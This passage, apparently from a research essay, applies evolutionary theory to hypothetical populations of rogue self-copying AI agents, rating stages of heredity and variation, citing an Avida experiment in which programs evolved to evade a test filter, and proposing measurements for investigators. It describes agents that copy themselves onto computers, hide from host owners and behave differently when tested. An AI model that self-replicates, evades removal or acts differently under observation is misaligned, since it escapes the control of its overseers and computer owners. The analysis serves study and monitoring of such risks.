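A rogue population might pass through the four stages below, though it could skip some or reach them in another order. The ratings are estimates based on the assumptions that all the agents descend from one model, that suitable computers are limited but not all taken, and that each agent with its own running state counts as an individual. The last three dimensions apply to single agents only by analogy.

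| Dimension (estimated ratings) | Exact copies restarted from weights | Copies that inherit notes | Copies that fine-tune themselves | Lineages that train successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity (H) | High: the weights match exactly | Medium: agents may shorten or rewrite notes | Medium: copies get their parent's exact weights, then change them | Low: a child may learn only part of what its parent knew |
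| Abundance of variation (V) | Low: all the weights are the same | Medium: notes differ but weights don't | High: notes and weights both differ | Medium: each child has new weights, but siblings may turn out alike |
| Continuity (C) | Medium: a rare copying error could do nothing or ruin the model | Medium: some edits change behaviour slightly and others reverse it | Medium: training can take tiny steps, but behaviour may still jump | Low: a small fault in the training code can ruin a child |
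| Dependence on intrinsic character (S) | Low: only circumstances differ | Medium: good notes help, but so do good hosts | Medium: learned skills work on many hosts, but finding hosts takes luck | Low: success depends mainly on reaching rare, powerful computers |
| Reproductive competition (α) | Medium: agents compete where computers are scarce | Medium: notes barely change how much computing a copy needs | Medium: fine-tuning adds somewhat to demand | High: training takes days of scarce computing time |
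| Bottleneck (B) | High: nothing from the parent's running state passes on | Medium: the parent may pass on few notes or many | Low: everything that training added to the weights passes on | Medium: the child starts from random weights but learns from a huge body of text |
| Germ–soma separation (G) | High: only the weights pass on | Low: any note may reach a copy | Low: an agent's work can change the weights its copies inherit | Medium: only training text passes on, but any of the parent's work may go into it |
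| Integration (I) | Medium: the parts need each other to run but also work in other agents | Low: notes can spread without the weights they started with | Medium: training fits the weights to the agent's own tools | Medium: a child learns to use its lineage's software, but the same text can train other models |

No column is high throughout. When exact copies start to inherit notes, V and S rise, but H, B and G fall. Moving from fine-tuning to training successors raises α, B and G but lowers H, V, C and S. Adding up the ratings would not show which stage gives selection the most scope, because a very low score on one dimension can cancel the effect of a high score on another.

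The breeder's equation, R = h²D, shows how H and V combine. Suppose each agent has a score *Z* for its disposition to copy itself, and its relative fitness is

W = 1 + 2(*Z* − average *Z*).

The selection differential D is then twice the variance in *Z*, and the response is

R = h² × 2 × Var(*Z*).

Exact copies have no variance in their inherited disposition, so their response to selection is zero. If agents that inherit notes have a variance of 0.01 and a heritability of 0.9, the response is 0.018 per generation. If trained successors have four times the variance, 0.04, but a heritability of 0.2, the response is slightly smaller, at 0.016.

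The fine-tuning column is the hardest to check. Hintze did not test this way of reproducing and knows of no system in which copies inherit and vary their training texts and selection acts on the differences. He would call the process "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution. The name suits an agent that chooses texts to improve itself, but selection could still act on differences between lineages that chose different texts.

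### Movement towards the paradigm

More generations give selection time to work and let inherited differences build up, though they don't raise any score directly. They also give habits that do raise scores, such as passing notes on word for word, time to spread. At the 30 to 60 minutes per copy that Air and colleagues reported, a lineage could in principle go through 8,760 to 17,520 generations in a year. By Hintze's estimate, training a child on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, which allows only 23 to 36 generations a year. Making a population of 100 such children on one consumer graphics card would take about four and a half years.

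Inherited variation helps most if it leaves the copying process intact. Some disease-causing bacteria have "contingency loci", stretches of DNA that mutate much more often than the rest. Hintze compares these to the controller in his game-playing lineage. Rogue agents could do something similar by keeping their copying software fixed and experimenting with their notes on how to find computers. Variation (V) would then rise with little loss of copying fidelity (H) in the parts that reproduction depends on.

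Scarce compute raises α, but it can also keep the population small, which gives luck more influence. A shortage that leaves room for 10,000 agents could strengthen selection on their traits, but if there is room for only ten, the outcome could be close to random.

S should rise as agents depend less on particular hosts. Suppose at first only agents that happen to reach one company's network can copy themselves, so their notes make little difference. If agents can later rent machines from many companies and run on several kinds of chip, an agent with good notes on renting can do well wherever it starts.

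### Movement away from the paradigm

Perfect copying stops new variation, as in Hintze's populations that switched off mutation. He notes that a language model, unlike an organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero. The population could still be harmful, because exact copying also preserves whatever goal the agents already have.

Deliberate redesign can also replace selection as the main source of change, as it would if agents directed their own evolution. Models that people develop on purpose provide some evidence of how strongly directed change can shape descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models on Hugging Face, traces licences, languages and tasks through families of models. Parent and child models often share a trait, but when a trait changes, the change is overwhelmingly "directed". People choose these traits, so the finding is weak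 evidence of what rogue agents would choose. But it shows that a population can have clear family trees and strong resemblance between parents and offspring, and still change mainly through something other than differences in copying success.

Shared updates reduce variation, as a single shared file of notes would, and may also concentrate control. Dennett reports Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that ideas behave less like a Darwinian population when power in a society is more unequal. A rogue population might also become less Darwinian if one agent wrote the updates and the rest installed them. That agent's goals would then matter more than the others' copying success.

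Hosts can make the population more or less Darwinian by removing agents. Wiping computers at random shortens lineages and makes survival depend more on luck, whereas selective removal favours agents that escape notice.

Rainey (2023), an evolutionary biologist, describes an experiment in Avida, a platform on which simple programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop faster-copying mutants from taking over. He ran each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Mutants soon evolved that stopped copying themselves in the test environment, escaped deletion and took over the main population. When he varied the test environment at random, mutants evolved that hedged their bets. These programs were far simpler than AI agents and made no plans, so selection alone can produce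 ways of evading an imperfect filter.

### Computing sites as ecological scaffolding

Patches of resources can also provide ecological scaffolding that gives a population Darwinian properties at the level of groups. *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality* (Black, Bourrat and Rainey, 2020) shows how this works with a mathematical model of cells that have no way of reproducing as groups.

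In their model, food lies in separate patches, and a single cell founds each patch. Its descendants multiply, run short of food and start to die off. At a fixed time, something outside the cells' control, such as wind or a tide, carries single cells to new patches. Each survivor is equally likely to be carried, so a patch with more living cells founds more new patches. Patches therefore have births and deaths. They also resemble their parent patches, because the single founder acts as a bottleneck.

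The timing of dispersal determines whether faster or slower growth evolves. At the growth rate Black and colleagues started from, the number of cells in a patch peaked after 16.5 units of time. When dispersal came after 10 units, while the cells were still multiplying, faster growth evolved. When it came after 30, slower growth evolved, even though fast-growing cells still beat slow-growing ones within any patch that had both. By then, patches full of fast growers had used up their food and had few living cells left to send out.

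Black and colleagues then added cells that could neither reproduce nor disperse, much like an animal's body cells. These cells disappeared if they did nothing useful, but late dispersal favoured them if they helped other cells disperse. The probability of producing one at each cell division then rose from near zero to about 0.08. A division of labour could thus evolve among cells whose groups started with no Darwinian properties of their own.

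The patches were not organisms, and Black and colleagues point out that the patches would lose their Darwinian properties at once without the separate food supplies and the dispersal. In a later experiment, the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* grew as mats in separate glass containers and had to alternate between forming a mat and producing cells that could start another. After ten of these life cycles, the mats' fitness had improved significantly, and the most successful lineage had evolved a genetic switch between the two phases. The lineages have since come to depend less on the structure that the experimenters imposed. *Individuality Through Ecology* (Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) develops this view that new kinds of individual can arise because of their surroundings.

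Separate computing sites could act as patches if each had limited capacity and agents seldom moved between them. Suppose each site starts with one agent, and its owner wipes it once 256 agents are running there. Fast agents double in number every day, and slow ones every two days. If a chance to reach new sites comes on day 6, a fast site has 64 agents to send and a slow site has 8. If it comes on day 14, the fast site has already been wiped, while the slow site has 128 agents. Slow copying is therefore favoured only if the chance to spread comes after the fast site has been wiped.

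The comparison depends on conditions that real networks may not meet. In the model, each patch has exactly one founder, all patches disperse at the same moment, and there is no movement between patches at other times. Black and colleagues say the effects persist, within limits, with larger founding groups and staggered dispersal, but they don't say the same of movement between patches, which computer networks make easy. With such movement, an agent that copied itself fast could leave a site before the owner noticed, or invade a site full of slower agents.

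Dividing a network into isolated sections could make its sites more like the patches in the model. It would also make new sites harder to reach, which would probably matter more, because a population that can't reach new sites disappears when owners wipe the old ones.

### When a component becomes part of a new individual

New Darwinian individuals can also form when different things start to reproduce together, as the ancestors of our cells and of their mitochondria did. Rainey (2026) argues in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that one partner could instead be something a lineage made for itself.

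On this account, a lineage first produces a component that affects its success. Parents then come to pass the component reliably to their offspring. If combinations of lineage and component vary, reproduce and pass on their differences, selection can act on each combination as a unit. Rainey calls this an autogenic transition, meaning one that starts from within.

Most components never become part of a new individual. An extra copy of a gene may change how an organism works, but it stays part of the same organism. Tools can change the course of human evolution without forming a new individual with their users. Occasionally, a component leaves its organism and evolves independently. Some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish began as cells of one animal and now spread between animals, mutating and undergoing natural selection separately from their hosts.

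Suppose the website agent writes a small program that finds free computers. At first the program is just a tool. If later agents each inherit their own version and can't copy themselves without it, agent and program reproduce as a pair, and selection can favour pairs that work well together. But if all the agents download the program from one archive, it remains a shared tool, however much they depend on it.

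Rainey's main concern is a possible union of humans and AI, and he describes three routes to it. AI systems that don't copy themselves could change the conditions under which people evolve. Self-copying AI systems could form partnerships with people. Or children could inherit AI systems from their parents, along with what those systems had learned. He also imagines businesses whose routines and knowledge are stored in an AI system, so that copying the system to a new place and recruiting people there produces a similar business.

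Only the partnership route requires AI that copies itself, and it works by aligning the reproductive interests of both partners. Rogue agents that hide from the owners of the computers they run on are more like transmissible cancers than like partners. The comparison is loose, because cancer cells don't start with goals that someone trained into them. Rainey describes his analysis of humans and AI as speculative, and says the line between evolution and design would stay blurred. His account helps to identify a new reproducing unit, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is to form or say what goals it would have.

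### Measurable signs of movement

Investigators could look for movement by taking the same measurements repeatedly.

| What to measure | How to measure it | What an increase would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance between parents and offspring in their goals | Give parents and copies the same tasks under the same prompts | Higher heritability, so selection on goals has more lasting effects |
| Number of copying generations | Record which agent copied which | More time for selection, but no higher score in itself |
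| Differences in inherited notes and weights | Compare the files that new agents receive | Higher V |
| Share of small edits with only small effects on copying | Change one inherited note at a time and test the results | Higher C |
| Consistency of each variant's success across hosts | Run different variants on the same set of hosts | Higher S |
| Copies that fail because another agent has taken the computer | Examine records of failed attempts | Higher α |
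| Share of the parent's running state that each copy receives | Compare the parent's files with the copy's | Lower B and probably lower G |
| Loss of performance when agents exchange parts | Swap notes or tools between agents | Higher I |

Some of the tools for tracing descent already exist. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) treats repeatedly fine-tuned models as a family tree, in which each model except the original has exactly one parent. Investigators can then count generations of fine-tuning. But the method assumes they have every model in the tree, so a missing intermediate model could make the count too low. Merged models don't fit this kind of tree because they have more than one parent, and comparing weights can't show the order in which exact copies appeared.

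*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) measures how similar a model is to its parent, grandparent, great-grandparent and unrelated models. In its language model tests, it used siblings in place of grandparents because both are two rounds of fine-tuning away. That may be reasonable for measuring similarity, but the difference between siblings and grandparents matters to an investigator who wants to know how long a goal has lasted.

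Measurements of goals should include agents on the hosts where they normally run, since Ofria's programs behaved differently in his test environment. Several signs should change together before anyone concludes that selection has more scope. Many generations alone would not show this, because ten thousand generations of exact copying would leave the weights unchanged. A sudden increase in variety might only mean that the agents had started summarising their notes carelessly. A stronger sign would be that copies increasingly shared their own parent's goal rather than another agent's, and that the same goals consistently led to more copies on many different hosts.
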